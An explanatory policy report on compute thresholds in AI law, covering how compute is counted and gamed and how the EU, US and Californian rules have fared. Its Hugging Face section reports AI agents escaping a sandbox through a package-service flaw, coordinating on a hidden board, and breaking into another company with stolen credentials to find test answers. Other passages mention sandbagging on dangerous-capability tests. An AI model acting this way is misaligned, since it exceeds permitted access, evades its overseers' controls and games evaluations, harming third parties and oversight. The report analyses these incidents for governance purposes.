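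Harm also depends on the targets' defences and on how many people use a model. Polls by Epoch AI and Ipsos found no detectable increase between June and September 2026 in the share of American adults experiencing cyber incidents, despite the release of Claude Fable 5 and other capable models. Such polls would miss a rare attack on a power grid or a bank, but they suggest that higher test scores do not quickly lead to more everyday crime. A law could account for the scale of use by counting users instead of operations. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) mentions the number of users as a possible threshold for a model's impact. However, that number is known only after release, when it may be too late to withdraw an open model.

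## How compute and the other measures are counted, and how they can be gamed

Developers can estimate training compute from the chips they used or from the model's size and the amount of training data. The two methods usually agree to within a factor of two. People disagree more about what counts as training, because developers now use a lot of compute for work that never directly changes the finished model's weights. The counting rules also affect how easily a developer could report less compute without making the model less capable.

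### Two ways to estimate training compute

The hardware method multiplies four numbers:

C = chips × seconds × top speed of each chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of their top speed that the chips achieve in practice. In its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission applies the method to an unnamed language model with 1 billion parameters. The developer reported 370,000 hours on H100 chips, or 1.33 × 10^9 chip-seconds. With a top speed of 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second and an assumed utilisation of 50 percent, the total is about 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP.

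The parameter method estimates training compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens (C ≈ 6ND). For another model in the guidelines, with 2.5 billion parameters and 12 trillion training tokens, it gives 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP.

The formula also makes the hardware figure for the 1-billion-parameter model look oddly high. A model that small would need about 110 trillion tokens to use 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP, but the most the guidelines give for any model is 36 trillion. Even 36 trillion tokens would imply a utilisation of only 16 percent, while language model training typically achieves 20 to 60 percent. Some of the chip time probably went to other work, such as running a larger teacher model.

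The hardware method includes everything that runs on the developer's own chips, but it can't separate work that counts from work that doesn't. It also misses work on other companies' chips. A chip performs about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, so using the top speed for the wrong number format can halve or double the result. The parameter method can assign operations to each stage of training, but outsiders rarely have the details it requires.

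Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models whose developers had published enough information for both. The estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68, and the R² was 0.897. R² measures how well one estimate predicts the other, so it would be 1 even if the hardware estimate were always double the other.

They propose that developers report both estimates and that regulators use the geometric mean. If the estimates are a and 1.4a, the mean is √(a × 1.4a), or about 1.18a, which is within 20 percent of both. This treats the two methods evenly but doesn't make either more accurate. An annex to the same study recommends the harmonic mean instead, which could change the result in a close case. For estimates of 8.5 × 10^24 and 1.19 × 10^25, the geometric mean is just above the EU's threshold of 10^25 and the harmonic mean is just below it.

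The Commission lets developers use any method they believe is accurate to within 30 percent of the figure they report. A developer could therefore honestly report 8 × 10^24 FLOP for a training run that took 1.04 × 10^25.

### What counts as training

Erben and colleagues propose counting a computation if it either directly updates the final model's weights or creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state.

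They apply the test to AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself. Choosing each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 operations, because the program searched through many possible continuations, while training on that move took only about 10^11. The moves were useful mainly for training that version of the program, so the searches count as training compute. A rule that counted only the training passes would miss more than 99 percent of the compute. Reinforcement learning for language models is similar when a model generates attempts and then learns from them.

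One proposal for distillation would count the operations a teacher model uses to produce predictions for the student, but not the teacher's own training. The rationale is that nobody can reliably work out how much of the teacher's training compute contributed to the student's abilities.

They would also exclude synthetic data that other models could reuse, since it resembles an ordinary dataset once it exists. They acknowledge that this conflicts with the preamble to the AI Act, which lists synthetic data generation among the activities whose compute counts. The Commission follows the preamble for data that is not publicly accessible. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it must count the compute for all 100. Public synthetic data does not count because developers may be unable to distinguish it from other public text.

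The table compares the study's proposal with the Commission's guidelines.

| Computation | Proposed rules | EU guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play during training | Counts | Would count as private synthetic data |
| Training a teacher model | Does not count | Does not count |
| A teacher's predictions for the student | Count | Not listed, but the general rule suggests they count |
| Reusable synthetic data, kept private | Does not count | Counts, including discarded samples |
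| Public synthetic data | Does not count | Does not count |
| Training a separate reward model | Usually does not count | Does not count |
| Trained models reused as parts of a mixture-of-experts model | Only the largest counts | All count |
| Failed experiments | Do not count | Do not count |

The rules on reused models can produce very different totals. Suppose a developer combines ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, into one mixture-of-experts model. Erben and colleagues' rule gives a total of 10^25 FLOP, while the Commission's gives 10^26. Erben and colleagues concede that their rule might let developers hide compute, but they have seen no evidence that this is becoming common.

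The guidelines also define training compute differently for different purposes, so one model could have two official totals. To decide whether a model poses systemic risk, a developer counts all the compute that contributed to its capabilities. For other models, the developer counts only the compute that directly contributed to updating the weights.

To limit paperwork, Erben and colleagues would let developers leave out minor operations that together use less than 20 percent of total compute, unless the regulator asks for them. They got this figure by rounding up the 18 percent gap between each estimate and the geometric mean. But a small share of compute can produce a large gain in capability. The reinforcement learning that turned DeepSeek-V3 into R1-Zero used about a fifth as much compute as pretraining, or 17 percent of the total, so it could qualify for the exemption. The regulator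 could ask for the figures only if it knew about the step.

### Lowering the parameter count

A measure is easy to game if a developer can lower it while keeping the model's capability. Parameter count is the easiest to lower this way. A developer can delete weights that contribute little, distil the model into a smaller one, or use the same weights in several layers. Rounding the weights to fewer bits shrinks the file but leaves the count unchanged.

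Better training can also make up for smaller size on a particular skill. Erben and colleagues report that models once needed about 34 billion parameters to score 80 percent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. With high-quality synthetic data, researchers raised the score of a model with 1.3 billion parameters from 45 to 68 percent, using about 2 percent of its original training compute. Small models still seem to reason less flexibly across subjects, so this result is stronger evidence about one narrow ability than about general capability.

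A model's parameter count can depend on whether the legal definition of a parameter includes weights that are zero. Some Nvidia chips support a pattern of sparsity in which half of the weights are zero. If Llama 3 405B used this pattern throughout, its count would be 405 billion with the zeros included and about 203 billion without them.

Mixture-of-experts models raise the same problem on a larger scale. A developer can lower the total count by choosing a dense design, or the active count by choosing a sparse one. A law could limit both counts and apply when a model exceeds either limit. That would stop developers from exploiting the gap between the two definitions, but a small, well-trained model would still fall under both limits.

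### Moving compute elsewhere

Compute is harder to lower than parameter count, but developers can move some of it outside the official total by shifting work to another model, another company or the period after release.

The teacher in distillation is the clearest example of another model doing some of the work. A less familiar example is the reward model, which scores a model's answers during reinforcement learning. Epoch AI notes that a company may generate millions of answers to train a reward model. OpenAI researchers partly credited their reward models for a gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Neither set of counting rules would normally count a reward model's training toward the main model's total.

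A second company might supply synthetic data or continue training a model it did not build. Under the Commission's wording, the compute used to generate private synthetic data counts even if the developer bought the data, but the developer may not be able to find out how much compute the seller used. Erben and colleagues warn that counting rules should not favour companies that buy such data over those that generate it.

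Pistillo and Villalobos describe a gap in laws that ignore fine-tuning. A developer with a model below the threshold could improve it through further training without crossing the threshold, even if training a better model from scratch would cross it. They estimate that fine-tuning starts to noticeably improve a model's general performance, by about 2 percent, once it uses 14.4 percent of the original training compute. They recommend counting fine-tuning compute when it exceeds 15 percent of the original. California's law and the EU's cumulative total already include fine-tuning, which largely closes the gap there.

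For models built from other models, they suggest that regulators allow for a compute saving of up to about tenfold. A student model trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP could then count as 2 × 10^25 FLOP. This adjustment would account for the teacher model's contribution without requiring its training records, but it would overstate the total for any student that saved less than the adjustment assumes.

A developer can also rely on users to use more compute after release. Training compute totals can't include this, because the amount depends on how people use the model.

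### Adjusting a complexity measure

Effective-complexity measures are harder to lower by adding or removing idle weights, but they depend on measurement choices that a developer could make in its own favour. The most serious is the choice of test data, because leaving out biology would hide a model's biological skills without changing the model.

If the law let developers choose the scale, each could defend a different value on technical grounds, and an outside expert would struggle to show that a low estimate was wrong.

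Parametrisation can have an even larger effect. The earlier model with four parameters and curvatures of 100, 10, 1 and 0.01 has 2.4 effective parameters by MacKay's formula at α = 1. If the developer expresses every weight in units a tenth as large, their numerical values become ten times larger and each curvature falls by a factor of 100. With α still at 1, the effective number drops to 0.6, but every prediction stays the same.

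A law could close most of these gaps by specifying the data, scale and parametrisation and having an independent laboratory do the calculation. The measure could still fall for legitimate reasons, for example when a network replaces memorised examples with a general rule.

### Loss and capability tests

Pretraining loss depends on the test text and how the tester presents it. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report on Jared Kaplan's post, Anthropic warns that developers could shift the measured loss by changing the training set-up or the evaluation format.

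Loss can be gamed because an extremely capable model could still score badly on it. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the deliberately silly example of a capable model that never uses the letter Z. The model would give almost no probability to any token containing a Z, so its loss would be very high whenever one appeared. If one token in 1,000 contained a Z and the model gave each a probability of one in a billion, those tokens alone would add about 0.02 to the average loss, equivalent to about a year's progress at OpenAI's pace before 2026. Larsen and colleagues still consider loss harder to game than a promise to write a convincing argument that a model is safe, because loss is at least a concrete number.

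Cotra and colleagues explain that OpenAI uses the same held-out code for every measurement. This makes the company's models comparable with one another, but outsiders can't repeat the measurement without the code. They could repeat it with a public test, but the test's text could leak into training data. Leakage lowers the loss and makes a model look more capable, so it would not help a developer stay outside a law's scope.

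Capability tests are a more direct measure of what concerns regulators than parameter count or compute. A developer can honestly report a lower parameter count or less compute for an equally capable model. To lower a test score without losing capability, it has to make the model underperform deliberately (sandbagging), which Erben and colleagues note is possible through prompting as well as training.

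Developers have some commercial incentive not to score low deliberately on general benchmarks, because customers look at the results. They have little such incentive on tests of dangerous capabilities. Few customers will reject a chatbot because it is bad at planning a cyberattack, and a low score is good publicity. A regulator using these tests would need to control the tools and inference compute available to the model, and confirm that the tested model is the one in service.

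| Measure | Can an honest figure fall while capability stays? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | Yes, easily | Smaller or sparser designs |
| Training compute | Yes, through better methods or work outside the total | Uncounted work |
| Effective complexity | Yes, unless the law fixes the method | Choice of data, scale and units |
| Pretraining loss | Yes, because a poor loss can hide strong post-training | Test format and later training |
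| Capability tests | Only if testing conditions are too loose | Deliberate underperformance |

For loss, the table refers to a worse result, since a higher loss makes a model look less capable.

### Efficiency and avoidance

Most techniques that lower training compute have ordinary commercial uses. Developers would distil models and choose mixture-of-experts designs even without regulation, because both save money. Using these techniques counts as avoiding a law only if the developer changes its plans to escape its duties under that law.

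Thresholds can influence technical choices even when developers act in good faith. Pistillo and Villalobos quote the legal scholar Sandra Wachter, who argues that a threshold encourages developers to optimise models to stay below it, which doesn't necessarily make the models less dangerous. Erben and colleagues similarly worry that developers may avoid techniques that use a lot of compute but might be valuable later. For example, if the law adds up the compute of every model in a merger, developers may avoid merging models even when the merged model would be only slightly more capable.

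A model's total training compute isn't enough to tell whether its developer stayed below a threshold on purpose. By the formula, DeepSeek V4 Pro's pretraining took 3 percent less compute than the EU's threshold, but that gap is much smaller than the likely error in the estimate, and post-training may have taken the model over the threshold. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP, but the company has recommended lowering the threshold to 10^25, so it probably wasn't trying to avoid regulation. The evidence reviewed contains no documented case of a developer training just below a threshold to escape a duty. Such a decision could easily go unnoticed, since most leading companies keep their totals secret.

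### Nvidia's A800 and H800

US chip export controls provide a documented example of a company designing products around a technical limit. In October 2022, the Commerce Department restricted exports to China of chips that both had a processing score of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The processing score was the chip's top speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation.

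Nvidia's A100 met both conditions. Its top speed of 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second gave a score of 4,992, and it exchanged data at 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which had the same top speed but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second. It later made the H800 by reducing the H100's rate from 900 to 400. Both chips complied with the rule.

The slower connections made it harder to use thousands of chips together, but they did not prevent large training runs. DeepSeek trained V3 on a cluster of 2,048 H800s, according to Erben and colleagues.

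In October 2023, a year after the original rule, the department removed the condition on data exchange, which brought both chips under the controls. Nvidia had avoided the rule by changing this feature, the less important of the two it measured. The department also added a test of processing performance relative to chip area, partly to stop buyers from replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones.

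AI laws that apply only when two conditions are met have a similar weakness. California's heavier duties, for instance, apply only to developers above both a compute and a revenue threshold. But developers probably have less to lose than Nvidia, which would have lost sales in a major market, because crossing a compute threshold mainly means having to test, document and report on a model. The chip case shows that companies will design around a limit when the stakes are high, but it doesn't show how often AI developers would do so to avoid these duties. Chip specifications are also public, so officials could see what Nvidia had changed.

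### Checking a developer's figures

The EU's rules and the revoked American order both rely on compute figures that developers report themselves. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that neither established an independent technical way to check those figures.

The easiest check is to compare several estimates of a model's training compute. A regulator can ask for the hardware and parameter figures, then make its own estimate from the energy used in training. Erben and colleagues would treat a more than tenfold difference as evidence of a breach. Honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, so this method could miss a developer that reported half its true total. It would also miss a developer that falsified all its figures consistently.

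They also suggest looking for models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. This is a weak test because Mertens and colleagues found that efficiency varies widely between models, so a strong result could come from either hidden compute or a better method.

Cloud companies' records of chip use provide more independent evidence. They give an upper limit on the compute used in a training run, but they don't cover chips that a developer owns. A developer could also divide its work among several providers. About 75 percent of data centres are outside Europe, and EU regulators may have no power to demand their records. Rules that require providers to verify their customers' identities would help connect a developer's records across providers, but only if providers and governments shared information.

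Software can sort the workloads in these records. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites classifiers that recognised AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten types of model. Even at that rate, false alarms could outnumber correct detections. If 100 of 10,000 workloads were training runs and the software was right 95 percent of the time for both training runs and other workloads, it would flag 95 training runs and 495 other workloads. Researchers have not systematically tested these classifiers against customers who disguise their work.

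Power use and heat can reveal an undeclared data centre, but they can't distinguish AI training from a climate simulation without other evidence. Meters built into chips could count operations directly. The H100 chip has performance counters, but they were designed for debugging and are not secure against tampering. A secure version could take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. Even an accurate meter would not show whether an operation trained the released model, ran a safety test or belonged to a failed experiment.

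Auditing the whole company would address some of these problems. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that developers log all their compute, sort it by purpose and publish the totals, with an outside auditor checking the records. They estimate that strong safeguards could limit the error to about 6 percent even if companies tried to cheat. Their main concerns include compute rented elsewhere and research filed under the wrong category, and they warn that companies can misreport both without intending to deceive. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* does part of this. It publishes how the company divides its compute and includes plans for outside evaluators to monitor such figures.

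Employees can reveal things that monitoring compute use would miss, such as an instruction to stop a run early because of a legal threshold. The AI Act extends the EU's existing whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the Act. These protections help only if someone knows about a breach and is willing to risk reporting it. Staff may see only their own part of a project, and when the counting rules are this uncertain, leaving a batch of synthetic data out of the total can look like an ordinary accounting decision.

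## What has happened under compute-threshold laws

Laws with compute thresholds have a short record. The EU's duties for models with systemic risk have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not impose fines until August 2026. California's law is eleven months old, and the American federal order lasted fifteen months. There is useful evidence on which models and incidents these laws cover, but much less on whether they have made anyone safer.

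### How many models are above the line

By April 2025, about 30 publicly available models had been trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and two of them with more than 10^26, according to Epoch AI data cited in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. These counts are outside estimates because many developers don't publish figures. The number of models under EU supervision may differ from these counts. For instance, the AI Act doesn't cover a model offered only in China, but it can cover a company that heavily modifies someone else's model.

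The same paper forecasts that 103 to 306 models will have passed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 will have passed 10^26 (both are 90 percent ranges). The forecast assumes that the total compute available for AI grows about fourfold a year. It also assumes that 40 percent of the total goes to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and that the rest goes to experiments and to running models for users. It then divides the training compute among runs of different sizes, following the pattern from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, about 90 percent of training compute went to models within a factor of ten of the largest.

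To reach the median forecasts of 165 and 81 models, developers would have to release an average of about 37 models a year above 10^25 and 21 a year above 10^26. It is too early to say whether they will, but the number of models above 10^25 does seem to be growing. In April 2026, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that observers expected tens of models to pass 10^25 in the coming months.

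The forecast for 10^26 looks less certain, because Anthropic, though only one company, has since disclosed that most of its 2026 models took less compute than that. The forecast also depends on how developers divide their compute. If only 20 percent of all compute went to training released models, the largest run in the forecast would be half as big, and fewer models would exceed either threshold. Officials would then supervise fewer models, but those below the threshold would be no less dangerous.

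### Supervision in the EU

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, can now demand documents, carry out its own evaluations and request access to a model. A company that breaks the rules can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover.

Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, puts the staff of the office's model-evaluation unit at 36, roughly one person for each model above 10^25 FLOP in April 2025. If the median forecast is right and the unit does not grow, there would be four or five models per person by the end of 2028. Many of those models would be old and need little attention, but someone would still have to process their paperwork.

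Notifications and disputes would be the best evidence of how well the threshold works. If providers often persuaded the Commission that models above 10^25 FLOP were harmless enough to exempt, the threshold would be too low or compute would be a poor measure of risk. If the Commission often designated models below the threshold, it would be set too high or compute would be missing models that the law should cover. But the Commission does not appear to have published the number of notifications or confirmed any designation or successful challenge, so outsiders cannot calculate either error rate.

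In November 2026 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents, according to a report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It wanted to know how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The requests do not establish that either company broke the law.

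In an open letter to EU leaders, several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell point out that the strictest duties depend on what providers declare about their own models. They ask the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, including the compute figures. Their concern is reasonable, since the 36 evaluators might never notice a developer that understates its compute.

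### The Commission's review of 10^25

In February 2026, an internal Commission note listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities for the AI Act, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The criteria for systemic risk had lower priority, though it was unclear whether the Commission meant to postpone them beyond 2026. By April, experts and EU governments had called for a new threshold, but Bertuzzi reported that the Commission had not committed to one. The version of the Act in force in late July still set the threshold at 10^25.

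The Commission may revise the compute threshold before it clarifies the criteria for designating models below it. A higher threshold would make clarifying those criteria more urgent. DeepSeek-V3, at a third of 10^25 FLOP, was already below the current threshold. If the threshold rose to 10^26 FLOP, the Commission would also need to designate Llama 3 405B to cover it.

Bertuzzi describes the review as an early test of whether the Act can adapt while remaining predictable. Developers need a stable rule because a large training run can take six months and they have to plan for it well in advance. The Commission could announce a new figure some time before it takes effect, but until then the old figure would keep producing whatever errors had prompted the change.

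### What Executive Order 14110 produced

The US executive order of October 2023 may have covered very few models. Its general threshold was 10^26 FLOP, and by the estimates in the Epoch AI database behind the 2025 forecast, no model released while the order was in force reached it. The largest model by training compute was Google's Gemini Ultra among 2023 releases, at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and GPT-4o among 2024 releases, at 3.8 × 10^25.

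The order also applied to companies still developing such models, so it could have produced reports about training runs in progress. In January 2024 the White House said that the Department of Commerce was using its powers under the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial production, to require reports from developers. That September the department proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, but it had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The department did not publish the companies' reports, so the public cannot judge whether they helped officials spot a danger.

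The 10^26 threshold remained in use after the order ended. The Biden administration had also used it in a January 2025 export rule, the AI Diffusion Framework, which the Trump administration abandoned that May. California and New York then adopted the same figure. It therefore became the standard American threshold before there was much experience of how it worked.

### The Hugging Face break-in

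California's law had been in force for about half a year when OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack and had switched off the safeguards that normally stop them. The models ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only link to the outside was a service for downloading software packages.

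The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and used it to move through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access. They then broke into Hugging Face, partly with stolen credentials, because they reasoned that it might hold the test's answers. Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. It detected and stopped the intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own test. OpenAI said the models involved included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model it had not yet released.

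METR later investigated and found that the agents had coordinated. About 1,200 of them found a hidden message board and 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face and that the company's controls had failed to contain them.

The incident was close to the kind of event that frontier AI laws are meant to reveal. But at a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports SB 53 requires, said it "did not meet the threshold" for reporting.

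### Why SB 53 did not require a report

There are two explanations for this, and each suggests a different fix. The first concerns the harm. KQED reports that a critical safety incident under SB 53 must involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, and that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Mission Local describes a short list of reportable incidents, which includes dangerously deceptive behaviour by a model only if it occurs outside an evaluation. Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face attack, which began during an evaluation.

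Another explanation comes from Sam McCandlish of Anthropic, who says that California's own review found that relying on 10^26 operations alone had kept incidents like this one out of the law's scope. If the models had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train, they would not count as frontier models under SB 53, whatever kind of harm was involved. OpenAI has not published the models' training compute, so outsiders can't check whether they fell below the threshold.

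State officials' public statements fit the first explanation better. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable, which concerns the incident rather than the model. But both explanations could be correct, because a report is due only if the model and the incident both qualify.

If so, legislators would need to change both conditions to guarantee a report on a similar break-in by a smaller model. Lowering the threshold to 10^25 would cover more models, but a break-in that injured nobody would still go unreported. Adding unauthorised access to the list of incidents would help only if the model was above the threshold.

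If the OpenAI models were below 10^26, the vetoed SB 1047 would probably not have covered them either. Its final version had the same threshold as SB 53, plus a cost of more than $100 million. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, believes SB 1047 would have covered the incident. The bill also required outside audits and a means of shutting models down, so it might have helped in other ways.

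Governor Gavin Newsom had already identified a version of this problem when he vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, objecting that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models "could give the public a false sense of security". A year later he signed SB 53, which had the same compute threshold but lighter duties.

The Hugging Face break-in was one of several incidents that companies did not have to report under SB 53. Mission Local reports that models from Anthropic and Meta also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, and that OpenAI agents took over a German website in May. The public learned about some of these incidents because the companies chose to disclose them, and OpenAI limited what outside investigators could examine. The investigators agreed not to assess its safeguards or its response, and looked only at an 18-day period, although OpenAI had noticed irregular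 activity in May.

It is also hard to tell how well companies follow the duties that do apply. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. Her remark does not prove that companies were breaking the law. Later that month, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the statute, which it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

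### California's two reviews

California is now reconsidering the law. In September 2026 Newsom signed *Executive Order N-9-26*, which cites apparent attempts to use AI products to make biological weapons, and agents that had worked to defeat companies' security. The order led to recommendations, which the state published on 18 November after consulting four outside experts.

According to *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. It could order a company to shut down a dangerous model in an emergency. It could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when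 he takes office in January, according to *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (Newsroom America, 2026).

Standards for every AI company would reduce the law's dependence on a compute threshold, but legislators would still have to decide who must pay for continuous outside testing. Testing that OpenAI could easily afford might put a firm with ten employees out of business. The cap on self-improvement depends instead on what a company does with a model, so it could apply even if the model was trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations.

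In the second, narrower review, the California Department of Technology must make its first yearly recommendations on SB 53's definitions by 1 January 2027. The department stopped accepting public comments through its official form on 1 June 2026, more than six weeks before Hugging Face revealed the break-in and six months before Anthropic's disclosure about compute. It can still consider both, since the statute requires it to assess recent developments.

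An earlier version of SB 53 let California's Attorney General change by regulation which developers the law covered. The State Assembly replaced that power with the yearly recommendations, so a new threshold now requires a new statute. This gives elected politicians control over the law's scope, but passing a statute is slow in a field where the compute needed for a given capability can halve in seven or eight months.

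A federal definition could settle the matter first, because SB 53 requires the department to follow a definition in federal law as far as it fits the state law's purposes. In November, Representative Lori Trahan released an updated version of one federal bill, the FRONTIER Act. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the bill would set a federal minimum for AI legislation and add a category of catastrophic risk from recursive self-improvement.

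### Raising the line or tying it to the largest runs

Erben and colleagues propose raising the EU's threshold to 10^26 so that regulators would be left with only 10 to 20 models, few enough for a small office to examine properly. They also suggest a relative threshold, which would not need constant revision because it would move with the largest training runs.

For example, the law could cover every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run so far. If the largest run used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts that this type of rule would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, with a range of 6 to 35. A fixed threshold would cover a growing number of new models each year, so the relative rule would give the EU's evaluators a much steadier workload.

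A threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run would also create problems that a fixed number avoids. Developers cannot calculate the threshold if their competitors keep their compute secret, so the regulator would have to collect the figures and publish it. One inefficient run could also raise the threshold substantially. Mertens and colleagues' estimate for GPT-4.5 implies about 4 × 10^27 FLOP. If that is correct, the threshold would be about 4 × 10^26 FLOP, and most of the Claude models released in 2026 would be exempt, including some that advanced the frontier.

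That example is also evidence against a fixed threshold of 10^26 operations. Erben and colleagues made their proposal in 2025, when outsiders generally assumed that the best models took well over 10^26 operations to train. The argument for examining only the leading models is still sound, but Anthropic's disclosure shows that a threshold of 10^26 may not identify them.

### Anthropic's 10^25 and the cost to smaller firms

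Since June 2026, Anthropic has argued for the opposite change, which would lower the American threshold to 10^25 and apply it to large developers. McCandlish argues that the higher figure misses capable models. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the change because rules it can easily afford might burden its competitors more, but the change would also put more of its own models under the law.

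David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to the proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOP on 30 November. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, he put leading models at about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times higher, and argued that the rule would therefore reach developers of much less capable models. Large companies can absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones, so the rule could strengthen the companies that already lead.

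By DeepSeek's figures, training V3 took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP and cost $5.6 million in chip rental. At the same rate, a run of 10^25 FLOP would cost about $17 million and a run of 10^26 about $170 million. A well-funded startup could afford the first but probably not the second, so Sacks is right that a threshold of 10^25 would by itself reach much smaller firms.

But Anthropic's proposal also considers the developer's size, so a startup that trained a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP would be exempt if it was too small to count as a large developer. The strength of the objection therefore depends on how the law defines "large". A threshold of $500 million in yearly revenue, as in California, would cover few startups, while a threshold of $20 million would cover many more.

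Sacks's comparison with 10^27 also looks weaker because McCandlish disclosed four days later that most of Anthropic's 2026 models, including some at the frontier, took less than a tenth of the compute Sacks associated with leading models. A threshold of 10^25 is therefore closer to the frontier than the comparison suggests.

### Regulating the developer

Some critics would look at the company instead of counting operations for each model. Ball and Ramakrishnan make the fullest case for this. A company's security, internal use of AI and testing procedures affect all of its models, including those it never releases. A law could cover any company that spends more than a set amount on AI research and development each year, and regulators could then examine how the company as a whole manages risk.

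The Hugging Face break-in is a good example of what they have in mind. At least one of the models was unreleased, and the danger came from its skill combined with a flawed sandbox and safeguards the company had switched off. None of this would show up in a total of training operations. A rule for the whole company would also avoid some of the disputes about counting, because it would not matter which model a batch of synthetic data belonged to.

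Revenue is a simpler test of size than training compute because companies already calculate their revenue and auditors already check it, whereas no independent system exists for checking training compute. The California State Assembly added a revenue test to SB 53, initially at $100 million, to avoid overburdening small startups. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz prefers revenue thresholds for a similar reason, but it also has a financial interest because it invests in AI startups that such a rule would exempt.

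A revenue test can apply too late, because a company usually builds a capable model before it succeeds in selling products. California's test uses revenue from the preceding calendar year, so a company that reaches $500 million during 2027 would not count as large until 2028. A spending test like the one Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest would cover a well-funded laboratory with no customers, but officials would have to decide which expenses count as AI research.

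A company's size doesn't show how dangerous its models are, either. A large retailer may earn billions and train only a small model to recommend shoes. Most proposals therefore also need a technical condition that limits the duties to companies working on advanced AI. In their report for California, Bommasani and colleagues likewise warn against using compute alone.

The table applies four possible rules to cases that differ in compute and revenue. It uses California's $500 million revenue threshold to define a large developer, though other definitions are possible.

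| Model | More than 10^25 FLOP | More than 10^26 FLOP | More than 10^25 FLOP and $500 million | More than $500 million alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 405B, from Meta | Covered | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Most 2026 Claude models, from Anthropic | At least some covered | Not covered | At least some covered | Covered |
| GLM-5.2, from Z.ai | Unknown | Probably not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
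| A startup's model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

Combining the lower threshold with a revenue test would cover big American companies and spare the startup, but it would also exempt GLM-5.2, despite its strong results in cybersecurity tests. A legislature could accept that gap, lower the revenue limit, or let officials designate individual models, as the EU does. Designation works only if officials notice the model and have the staff to examine it.

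These choices remain open even in California, where SB 53 is already in force. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, lists which companies to cover among the decisions that will shape how the state manages AI risk for years. New York and Illinois have copied much of SB 53, so a change in California could influence their laws too.

### Whether the thresholds have reduced harm

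Nobody has shown that a compute threshold has prevented an attack or an accident. The Hugging Face break-in happened while the EU's duties and California's law both applied, so the laws did not prevent every serious incident. But one failure does not show that the laws have no effect, because companies may have avoided other incidents when they had to test a model or improve their security.

The worst harms are also too rare to measure a law's effect by counting them. If the chance of an AI catastrophe were 1 percent a year and the law cut it to half a percent, the chance of ten years without one would rise from about 90 percent to about 95 percent. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore be little evidence of whether the law worked.

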